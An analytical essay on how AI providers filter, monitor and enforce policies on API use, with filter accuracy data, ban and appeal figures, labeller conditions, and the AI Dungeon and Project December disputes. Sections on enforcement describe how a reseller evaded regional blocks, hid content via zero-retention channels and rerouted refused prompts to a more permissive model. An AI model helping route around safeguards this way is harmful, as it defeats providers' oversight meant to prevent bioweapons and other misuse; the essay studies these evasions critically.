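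A third group of errors comes from fiction. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes an audit in which researchers had ChatGPT's underlying models write television scripts and collected more than 250,000 outputs from the moderation endpoint. The endpoint flagged scripts for violence very often, especially for crime and horror series. Many of these flags may be correct by the endpoint's definition, but they are unhelpful to a screenwriter because the definition doesn't distinguish a murder in a script from one that somebody is encouraging.

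### Filters in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI still offered omni-moderation-2024-09-26, a moderation model from September 2024. It accepts text and images and has 13 categories, including two for advice on illegal acts. Customers can request its scores together with an answer from a model as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores by category on what appears to be the same public test data as in 2022. The score for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832, and the score for graphic violence rose from 0.606 to 0.822. The score for hateful text barely changed, from 0.797 to 0.790, and the score for threats against groups fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.711. Some definitions have changed, so small differences mean little. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model and notes that they don't cover newer datasets or models.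 It also reports better accuracy than the previous version in forty languages, but gives no score for any of them.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, so customers who set their own thresholds will need to recheck them. A score of 0.8 from a new version may not mean what it meant before, and an unchanged threshold could start blocking far more or far less content.

A newer approach is to give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it. The customer describes what is forbidden in ordinary language, and can change a rule by editing the description instead of labelling thousands of examples and retraining a classifier. *SimpleSafetyTests* compared this approach with fixed classifiers on 3,000 language model responses to dangerous requests. Of these responses, 608 were unsafe.

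| Filter | Unsafe responses recognised | Safe responses recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written instructions | 95% | 88% |
| Mistral's model with written instructions | 75% | 38% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 29% | 81% |
| Perspective API | 18% | 86% |

OpenAI's endpoint did badly partly because it had no category for some of the harms. It recognised 4% of the unsafe responses about scams and none about illegal items. The categories added in 2024 may have narrowed this gap. But the endpoint also recognised none of the unsafe responses about physical harm, even though it had a category for violence. Mistral's model had written instructions but still wrongly flagged 62% of the safe responses as unsafe.

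GPT-4's result looks less impressive at realistic base rates. If it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in the invented example above, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the safe responses in the test were answers to dangerous requests and so were harder to judge than a summary of customer complaints. Running a large model on every text also costs more than running a small classifier.

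Developers of open-weight models can use filters too, and several companies and research groups have published language models trained for this purpose. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists ShieldGemma 9B as covering sexually explicit and dangerous content, hate and harassment, and WildGuard as covering more categories, including fraud, private information and misinformation. It lists both as English only.

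Azure customers still report false alarms from the content filter. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a vaccination assistant that answered only from government and public-health material. According to Rota, the assistant could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but the filter blocked harmless attempts to correct misinformation. Nobody appears to have verified the report independently, but the error is plausible because a correction usually has to repeat the false claim.

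## Monitoring traffic and acting on violations

A flag from a content filter doesn't show whether a customer made a mistake, misunderstood a rule or set out to break it, so someone has to find out and decide what to do. OpenAI monitored its API for this purpose while it still reviewed applications, and relied on monitoring more after it ended the review in November 2022.

In March 2022, OpenAI described its early work on monitoring and enforcement, mentioning token quotas, rate limits, systems for detecting and responding to misuse, and detailed reviews after incidents. It gave no thresholds, staff numbers or error rates, and it described no appeals process. The general order of the work is clear from this description, but how OpenAI's staff handled individual cases must mostly be inferred.

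### Limits on volume

A rate limit slows abuse, while a token quota caps its total volume. With a limit of 60 requests a minute and no quota, a spammer could generate 2.6 million 100-word texts, at about 133 tokens each, in 30 days. A monthly quota of 2 million output tokens would stop the spammer at about 15,000 texts, but the spammer could reach that number in a little over four hours.

Rate limits are easy to apply because software can count requests without interpreting them. They also give the provider time to notice abuse before it grows. OpenAI found that rate limits meant to curb spam also let honest customers control their spending. A limit on a developer's API key doesn't stop one end user from using most of the allowance, which is presumably why OpenAI also required developers to rate-limit their own users.

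However, quotas apply per account, so a user with ten accounts has ten quotas. The accounts that tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models in July 2026 averaged fewer than four requests each, and any limit low enough to stop them would have been too low for ordinary customers.

### Choosing what to read

OpenAI reported in March 2021 that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day. Reading them all would have taken 37,500 people working every day without pausing to think. That total excludes prompts, which would have increased it, probably by a lot.

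Hiring on that scale would have made no commercial sense. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that, under contracts signed in late 2021, OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour for people to read and label text. At that rate, $100 paid for an eight-hour day of reading, or about 120,000 words, while the same amount bought a customer about 1.2 million words from Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. Reading everything would therefore have cost roughly ten times what OpenAI charged to generate it, whatever the size of the service.

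An account's traffic as a whole gives monitoring software more information than a single text. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. An account that generates 1,000 harmless texts will get about 20 flags, and will very rarely get more than 35 by chance. An account with 60 flags is therefore worth reviewing, even if no single flag would be. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are random, but they aren't. A crime novelist might get 60 flags because the filter repeatedly mistakes fictional murders for violations. The count can identify unusual accounts, but a person still has to find out why they are unusual.

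If reviewers read only the texts that the software selects, they won't learn what it misses. Reading a random sample helps, but not much when abuse is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random texts and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. At 100 words per text, OpenAI's output in March 2021 came to 45 million texts a day, so even with that result, there could have been almost 45,000 violations a day.

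### Investigation, penalties and appeals

An investigator reviewing a suspicious account needs to work out what the customer was doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives examples of the evidence investigators use. One group of accounts wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI thought the operators were in mainland China because they wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, worked mostly during mainland business hours and hid their location with VPNs, which route traffic through another country. Other cases needed less deduction, such as that of a user in Cambodia who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

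The investigator also needs a rule to apply. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had taken longer to address some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Without a policy, a company has to decide what to forbid while the abuse continues, and the customer can fairly object to being penalized for something the company had not prohibited.

A warning gives an honest developer time to add a missing safeguard, but a spammer can use that time to finish sending spam. Suspension stops either developer, but it also cuts off every end user of the product, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong. If the developer sends end-user IDs, the provider can ask the developer to remove one person instead.

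Even a long investigation may not reveal a user's intent. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned working scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported the development of biological weapons. It said it could not assert that they meant any harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A provider that waited for proof of intent in such a case might act too late. Acting without that proof would be hard to defend for spam, where a mistaken delay does much less harm.

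An appeal lets the customer supply facts that the investigator lacked. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user logs in with the disabled account and fills in a form, and the safeguards team can then look further into the reason for the ban.

Reviewing cases may show staff that a rule was wrong. OpenAI at first capped the length of generated text because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. The caps had also restricted honest customers who wanted to write longer text.

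### What the provider cannot see

In May 2026, Anthropic's automatic checks blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models. The reseller sent their traffic through the United States to get around the regional block. When Claude refused a prompt, the reseller's software sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

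Neither company could see the whole operation from its own traffic. Anthropic could see the prompt Claude had refused but not the competitor's answer to it, and the competitor presumably didn't know about the refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay. The operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks the research was continuing with Claude's help.

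A provider also cannot see what happens to text after it reaches the customer. To find out what became of a generated comment, OpenAI has to search for it on social media. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, some posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason. If so, OpenAI cannot reliably predict a post's influence from its text, even though it can read that text in full.

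The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI saw this evidence only because the user came back. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a campaign was prevented, and in most cases the provider would have no way of finding out whether it went ahead.

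### Logs and customers' privacy

Investigators need records, but customers have good reasons not to want them kept. Prompts can contain medical notes, legal advice or plans for an unannounced product. The provider's staff may read them, and stored data can leak, as players of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon found in 2021.

Under the 30-day retention limit that OpenAI adopted in March 2023, an investigator who first notices an account after 60 days of activity can read only the last 30 days of its traffic. A provider could keep less revealing records for longer, such as request counts and filter scores. These might show that an account's behaviour changed on a certain day, but they would not include the text itself.

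Microsoft can exempt approved Azure customers from human review, and some providers offer zero data retention, under which they do not store prompts and answers after processing them. With zero retention, a classifier can still check each text as it passes through, but the provider cannot reread earlier requests if a pattern emerges later. The reseller that Anthropic banned had used a zero-retention channel, which Hindustan Times describes as a means of hiding the content.

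Hospitals and weapons researchers have good reasons to want this kind of secrecy, so a provider learns little about a customer from a request for it. Stricter checks beforehand, like Microsoft's, help only if the customer who passed them is the one sending the prompts. A respectable company can pass the checks and then resell access to users the provider has never vetted.

### The people who labelled harmful text

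People generally have to read and label many examples of harmful text before software can search for it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen people in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content and to removing such content from training data. It later built the tool into ChatGPT.

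Perrigo investigated their conditions for TIME, reviewing hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewing four workers, who remained anonymous to protect their livelihoods. Sama disputed much of what he found:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

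A labeller who reads 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes for one who reads 70. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and reading 1,000 words takes four minutes at an ordinary speed. If the workers' figures are right, they had little time to think about a difficult passage or see a counsellor. All four said the work had scarred them mentally.

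Most of the labellers earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The lowest-paid labellers took home less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time. Sama said the $12.50 an hour it charged OpenAI also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders. It declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74 an hour.

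OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling and let workers refuse any task without penalty. This suggests OpenAI relied on its contractor's assurances.

The arrangement ended over a different project. In February 2022 Sama delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images to OpenAI. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began, and that it stopped as soon as its staff raised concerns. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such material and had not opened the images. Managers told workers that Sama was instead reacting to a TIME article, published on 14 February, about its Facebook moderators. On 17 February,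 Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI.

Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to work that did not pay the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. One said that the team had told managers the work "was a way to provide for our families".

In a footnote to its lessons from running the API, published on 3 March 2022, OpenAI called the mental health of such labellers "an industry-wide challenge". Three months later, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended that providers hold contractors to well-specified standards, such as letting labellers opt out of a task. This protection is useful, but opting out would have been costly for Sama's workers if it meant losing $70 of roughly $240 a month.

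### What threat reports count

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. For selected cases, they describe who probably controlled the accounts, what those people did with the models and how far the results spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported by October of that year. A network might consist of a few accounts or several hundred, so the total is a poor measure of the amount of misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two "clusters" of accounts without giving the number of accounts in either. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI also did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed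 that October.

Much of the evidence comes from what the offenders typed. In one romance scam, their messages suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. People also exaggerate to impress whoever is paying them. CNA reported that the Russian operators had asked OpenAI's models to find events they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI therefore also looks for effects outside its own service and rates influence operations by how far they spread. It gave the June campaigns the lowest rating. The Russian campaign received the second highest because politicians in several countries had probably commented in response to it.

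Readers can't tell from these cases what ordinary misuse looks like. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company has identified. Companies may also choose cases for other reasons. The June campaigns criticised American data centres and technology policy, and OpenAI linked one of them to false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI had a direct interest in publicising these findings, though they may well be correct.

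Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample is a better basis for describing common methods than a few striking cases, though it too includes only users Anthropic caught.

### Bans, appeals and error rates

In March 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its later threat reports don't give the totals an outsider would need to calculate how often it acts or how often it is wrong. But OpenAI says it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that belong to campaigns to copy its models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

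Anthropic publishes company-wide totals every six months. The following figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026), except those for late 2025, which come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that repeats Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
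|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the totals don't show why. They combine bans for repeated violations of Anthropic's usage policy, for signing up from an unsupported country and for breaking its other terms. The increase could reflect more abuse, more customers, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups. One person can also lose many accounts, as the reseller did.

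Anthropic says it made 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against known material, and most of the rest came from a classifier that detects new material.

The appeal figures give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. In early 2026, Anthropic reinstated 42,000 accounts after appeals, about 0.4% of the number it banned. If the people who didn't appeal had been just as likely to win as those who did, it would have reinstated about 1.2 million. That is probably too high an estimate of mistaken bans, because a spammer with a hundred accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest customer who has lost their only one. But the 42,000 leaves out honest customers who gave up, and any whose valid appeals a reviewer may have rejected.

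None of these figures includes the violations that Anthropic missed. To estimate those, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of the accounts it had not acted against, and its staff would have to read the private text of customers they had no reason to suspect.

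## Two disputes over enforcement: AI Dungeon and Project December

It is hard to tell from published totals how enforcement affects a customer's product and its users. Two disputes from 2021 are documented in more detail. Latitude, which made the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, infuriated many of its players by accepting OpenAI's demands. Jason Rohrer, who made the chatbot site Project December, lost access to GPT-3 after he rejected the demands OpenAI made of him.

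### A showcase without the usual filter

In AI Dungeon, a player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2. Utah Business reported that a hundred thousand people played it in the first week and more than a million within six weeks. Latitude got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and charged $10 a month for a version that used it, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020).

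OpenAI promoted the game in its marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do. It required most customers to use its content filter but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). This was probably because a filter that blocks sex and violence would spoil many fantasy adventures. But AI Dungeon let people prompt GPT-3 for almost anything, which was what OpenAI's reviewers worried about most in other products.

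Within days of AI Dungeon's launch, before the game used GPT-3, Latitude co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that its sexual text had made some players deeply uncomfortable. In the early months, players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode and banned players when it learned they had generated such scenes. But as late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that Latitude would rather help players avoid content they disliked than "clamp down on things".

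### The filter of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, after OpenAI raised concerns, Latitude began testing an automatic filter for sexual content involving minors. It didn't warn players, who began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and speculated about the cause. Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day.

The filter made some obvious mistakes. It flagged an "8-year-old laptop", apparently mistaking the number for a child's age. According to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player had used a swear word. In another of that player's stories, it wouldn't let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of text it should have caught but didn't.

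Many players were more upset that Latitude's staff could read a private story after it was flagged and, if they thought the flag was correct, might look through the player's other stories too. Walton said people read stories only in "very few cases". One man told Vice that he used the game to explore fantasies his wife didn't share. Another player used it to deal with their own experience of child sexual assault. A rule against sexual content involving children is partly meant to protect people like the second player, but a filter for that content is especially likely to flag what they write.

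Latitude at first let the filter ban players automatically, and later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Some players lost their accounts over text the model had written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories it had not screened properly, and players found unsafe material in them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. According to AI Dungeon's help pages, it then discovered that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data, so the new model could still produce forbidden scenes that players hadn't asked for.

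The game's Google Play Store rating, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter appeared. Moderators of the unofficial Discord server temporarily shut it down because they couldn't keep up with the complaints.

Latitude says it had to moderate stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. This would have been a large job for a company with 20 employees. Players were creating roughly 86,000 stories a day that April, so if the filter had flagged 1% of them, staff would have had to check 860 a day. Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021, apparently while it was still using OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have relaxed its demand by then, or the demand may have been less specific than Latitude suggests.

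### The sample of 188,000 stories

The estimate of 86,000 stories a day comes from a security breach. On 18 April 2021, a researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found that a flaw in AI Dungeon's own API exposed every private story in the game. The researcher had reported the same flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it had returned. This time the researcher downloaded 343,000 stories that players had created over four days, and told Latitude the next day. The researcher published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) on 28 April, after Latitude had fixed the flaw.

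The researcher cut the collection to 188,000 stories by discarding copies and keeping no more than five stories per player. The analysis covered only what players typed, leaving out the model's text, the opening scenarios and multiplayer games. The researcher counted a story as explicit if it contained a word with only a sexual meaning. By this test, 59,100 stories, or 31.4%, were explicit. A looser test that included ambiguous words raised the share to 46.3%.

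The researcher called these percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But they could also exaggerate how much of the game was erotica, because one crude joke was enough to make a whole story count, and the average story in the sample had about 21 entries from the player. The percentages are also of stories, not players, although the researcher wrote that almost half of the "userbase" was involved.

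The researcher did not measure how many stories contained sexual content involving children. The 31% figure shows that sexual play was common and that the private stories were highly sensitive, but not how often players broke the rule Latitude was trying to enforce. Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content of any kind.

Latitude admits in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell players about the breach. Players learned of it from the researcher two days after the filter appeared, while Latitude was asking them to trust its staff with their stories.

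### Who found the problem

OpenAI and Latitude disagree about how the dispute began:

| | OpenAI's account, as told to Wired | Latitude's account |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A new monitoring system revealed the content in April 2021 | Latitude noticed it in early 2021 in stories that players had published |
| First contact | OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action | Latitude started the discussion with OpenAI |
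| Cause | Players typed words that led the game to generate the scenes | Players were partly responsible, but so was unsafe training data at both companies |
| Filter | Latitude must now use OpenAI's filter | Latitude could quickly build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which was too restrictive |

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, later gave a third account in *Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next. He doesn't name the game in the passage, but his description fits AI Dungeon. He says he discovered the problem in spring 2021, which supports OpenAI's version. He also says the AI itself sometimes introduced the sexual content, which supports Latitude's.

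The two companies may have found different parts of the problem. Latitude could see what players published on its site, while OpenAI could see private play passing through the API. Latitude might have raised the published stories first, and OpenAI might then have found many more with its new monitoring. The accounts of the filter may also be compatible, if OpenAI first offered a choice and then insisted on its own filter when Latitude's worked badly. Nobody outside the companies can settle this without their correspondence.

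It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a rule against this content before the dispute. Utah Business wrote that the content violated terms of service. Latitude says that OpenAI changed its content policy after the two companies had talked. OpenAI's changelog lists no policy change between 12 March and 4 August 2021, and OpenAI did not add content guidelines until that November. It might still have told Latitude about a new rule privately. OpenAI later admitted that it had been slow to address some misuse because it lacked a clear policy, which fits Latitude's version fairly well.

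Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some decisions about content are difficult, "but not this one". He was right about the rule itself, and Latitude agreed with it. The difficult decisions were how accurate the filter had to be, who could read a private story, and how much time Latitude had to get this right. Latitude says it had very little time and that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

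### The Taskup leak

On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that somebody had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude traced them to Taskup, a company it had never used, and asked OpenAI about it. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor had been using Taskup. One of Taskup's contractors had posted the excerpts.

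The contractor labeled text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. Some of that text came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude says OpenAI shared it without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story. Nobody published that information, and OpenAI told Latitude it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

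Players had objected for the previous month that Latitude's staff might read their stories. Meanwhile, workers two companies removed from OpenAI were reading some of them. Latitude didn't know this, so it couldn't have told players. Each contractor who labels real traffic for a filter is another person who can leak it. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by removing names and places before sending out the text, or by asking Latitude first.

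Latitude delayed telling players about the leak. It attributes the delay to its lawyers, who wanted to finish reporting to European data-protection authorities first, and to OpenAI, which had to approve all communications at the time and took longer than Latitude wanted. OpenAI could therefore delay a customer's announcement of a leak that had begun with OpenAI's own vendor. The only detailed account comes from Latitude, which had an interest in sharing the blame.

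### Latitude changes provider

By the end of 2021, Latitude had moved AI Dungeon from OpenAI's models to cheaper ones from AI21 Labs, and also used some open models. The dispute was probably not the only reason. At its peak that year, Latitude was spending nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service, according to Newsio's *ChatGPT and generative AI are booming, but the costs can be extraordinary* (2023). AI21 Labs later presented Latitude as a success story in a case study, and Plushcap's summary of it mentions both high costs and OpenAI's creative restrictions.

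Those restrictions became tighter while Latitude was deciding. In April, a player had written on Discord that a ban on underage content was fine, but that the rules would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time". Latitude had promised to keep allowing sexual content between consenting adults, but in November OpenAI prohibited adult content for all its API customers. Adler says this followed months of debate about users' freedom, so the expansion was not arbitrary, but the player was right that the rules would expand. In February 2025, however, OpenAI began to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Fortune (2025) reported, and later that year it announced erotica for adults.

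Latitude now says that it doesn't depend on a single provider and never moderates unpublished stories. It also encrypts stored stories, but it has to decrypt the parts that a model needs to continue the plot. Encryption therefore helps protect players if someone breaks into Latitude's storage, but it doesn't prevent a model's provider from reading what Latitude sends.

### Project December and the simulated fiancée

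Rohrer, an independent game designer, had experimented with GPT-2. In the summer of 2020, one of his Twitter followers sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta, which he was not supposed to have. He used it to connect GPT-3 to a website where anyone could pay $5 to chat with a bot. Visitors could choose one of Rohrer's own characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or create a new one by writing a short description and an example of how it talked. Fagone (2021) tells the story in *The Jessica Simulation*, written for the San Francisco Chronicle.

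In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, made a bot based on his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012. He gave it a few lines from her old messages and a paragraph about her. The first conversation lasted ten hours, on and off. A grief therapist had once asked him to write letters to Pereira as if she would receive them, but he had found that illusion hard to sustain. The bot replied to him, and although he knew it was software, he could tell it things he wished he had said while she was alive. The bot made mistakes, once calling Pereira's sister "our daughter".

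Barbeau thought the conversations helped. Over the following months he felt calmer and less guilty about having outlived Pereira. His report can't show how the bot would affect other grieving people, because he is only one person and had sought out the experience. Pereira's mother was glad if the conversations comforted him, but didn't want to read them. Pereira's sister Amanda doubted that they were healthy and asked whether he would have to grieve again if the AI became unavailable.

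Because GPT-3 was expensive, Rohrer had given each bot on the site a limited supply of credits, and the bot "died" when they ran out. Barbeau had once seen Samantha beg for its life at the end of a conversation, which disturbed him even though he felt no attachment to the bot. He stopped talking to the Jessica bot with about a third of its credits left so that he would never see it do the same.

### OpenAI's three conditions

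Fagone's article appeared in July 2021 and brought many new visitors to Project December. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which summarises a report in The Register, OpenAI raised its concerns just days after the article came out. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an email in which OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in the site, and said that it wanted to help Rohrer bring it into line with its policies. He would have to meet three conditions:

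- Users could no longer create their own bots.
- The site would have to filter sensitive topics.
- Rohrer would have to monitor conversations for toxic language.

In a podcast interview before the cut-off, Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI was worried about people taking a bot's advice. For example, a depressed person might ask whether to kill themselves and be told yes, or an undecided voter might ask whom to vote for. Futurism reported that OpenAI was also concerned about people training bots to be racist or overtly sexual. OpenAI made nobody available to Fagone and did not respond to The Register, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Rohrer's statements and the emails he received.

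Rohrer thought the danger "laughable" and said that consenting adults could decide for themselves whether to talk to an AI. He also objected to recording and flagging conversations, which he considered the most private kind because no other person took part. Rohrer normally couldn't see his users' chats, but every GPT-3 conversation on the site passed through OpenAI's computers, so users already depended on OpenAI's discretion whether or not he added monitoring.

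He also argued that only software that understands language can judge whether a text is safe, and that the only software capable of this was GPT-3, the system OpenAI considered unsafe. He was partly right. In a 2023 comparison of filters, a general language model with written instructions recognised far more unsafe answers than OpenAI's specialised classifier did. But this weakens his case against filtering, because it means OpenAI could eventually have used a large language model to check the conversations.

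OpenAI's concern about suicide was reasonable. Barbeau had a history of depression, and people who want to talk to the dead are more likely than most to be in distress. The concern about voting advice was weaker, since people get bad political advice from many sources. OpenAI's conditions were poorly matched to these risks. Filtering and monitoring might have caught a conversation about suicide, but banning custom bots would have ended Barbeau's use of the site, the best-known example of someone benefiting from it.

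Rohrer refused, and on 1 September 2021 he announced that OpenAI had sent him "Samantha's death sentence". He told the bot that it would be shut down at ten the next morning. The Algorithmic Bridge gives 11 September as the date of Samantha's end. That may be when Rohrer retired the character, because Futurism reports that Samantha continued for a while on weaker models before he decided to end it. The weaker models available to him were GPT-2, which users had been able to choose from the start, and GPT-J, which he had connected before the cut-off.

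Writers disagreed about whether OpenAI had treated Rohrer fairly. An opinion article in The Next Web (2021) called Project December a "silly little snake oil project" that OpenAI had no duty to support. The Algorithmic Bridge asked whether OpenAI was protecting itself from bad publicity, and accused the company of letting the site launch and then shutting it down. The accusation seems mistaken, since Rohrer said he had been "flying under OpenAI's radar". But the timing suggests that publicity mattered. The site had run for about a year in breach of OpenAI's ban on open-ended chatbots, and OpenAI acted only after a newspaper described the site and Rohrer asked for more capacity.

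### Late decisions and no independent appeal

OpenAI may not have had a clear rule when it confronted Latitude, but it did have one against products like Rohrer's and enforced it late. The delay made enforcement more painful in both cases, because by then AI Dungeon's players had months of private writing on the service and some of Project December's users had become attached to their bots. If OpenAI had applied its usual review to either product in 2020, it would have disappointed the developers, but few other people would have had anything to lose.

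OpenAI could still have limited the damage in 2021. Latitude could have used its filter to block forbidden passages without banning players or opening their other stories, at least until it knew how often the filter was wrong. OpenAI could have let Rohrer's existing bots run until their credits expired while preventing people from making new ones. These measures would have left some risk for a few weeks. That might have been too much for sexual content involving children, but it seems acceptable for a bot that had been available for a year.

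Neither developer could appeal OpenAI's decision to anyone outside the company. Rohrer could argue by email with OpenAI, which had made the rule and was about to enforce it. Latitude could negotiate, and perhaps had more influence because it was a large customer that OpenAI had publicized, but it used no other provider's models and couldn't risk losing access to OpenAI's. Players had even less recourse. They could complain to Latitude if the filter wrongly flagged them, but they had no contract with OpenAI and couldn't challenge the policy behind the filter. Latitude didn't work on a way for players to report false positives until the filter was in use.

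### Where the players and bots went

OpenAI's enforcement quickly moved some of this activity elsewhere. Within days of Latitude's announcement, more than 6,000 people had joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a new storytelling service that had not yet released a test version. NovelAI planned to use EleutherAI's open-weight model GPT-Neo. Utah Business reported that thousands of prospective users were turning to services like NovelAI as they cancelled their AI Dungeon subscriptions.

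They were accepting a much weaker model. Rohrer's users faced a similar loss of quality, and he ended Samantha rather than keep a less convincing version. So withdrawing GPT-3 was a real loss for users in 2021, even where it didn't stop a use altogether. The loss would be much smaller today, since open models lag less behind proprietary ones.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the users who left AI Dungeon wanted the content that OpenAI had banned. Most of the complaints that reporters recorded were about privacy and content being wrongly flagged, so many of those who left had probably done nothing that OpenAI objected to. OpenAI could no longer monitor anyone who did want the banned content and found it on a service running GPT-Neo.

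## Misuse that was predicted and misuse that was found

OpenAI's disputes with AI Dungeon and Project December were about sexual content and a simulated fiancée. Researchers who examined GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021 had worried mostly about propaganda and extremism.

### The fears of 2020 and 2021

When OpenAI launched its API, there was little sign of anyone misusing language models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes how the company watched websites with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Brown and colleagues kept watching such forums and found fewer experiments and no successful ones. The discussions tended to follow press coverage. State-backed groups rarely plan in public, so Brown and colleagues also consulted professional threat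 analysts, who had noticed no change in those groups' operations since GPT-2 came out.

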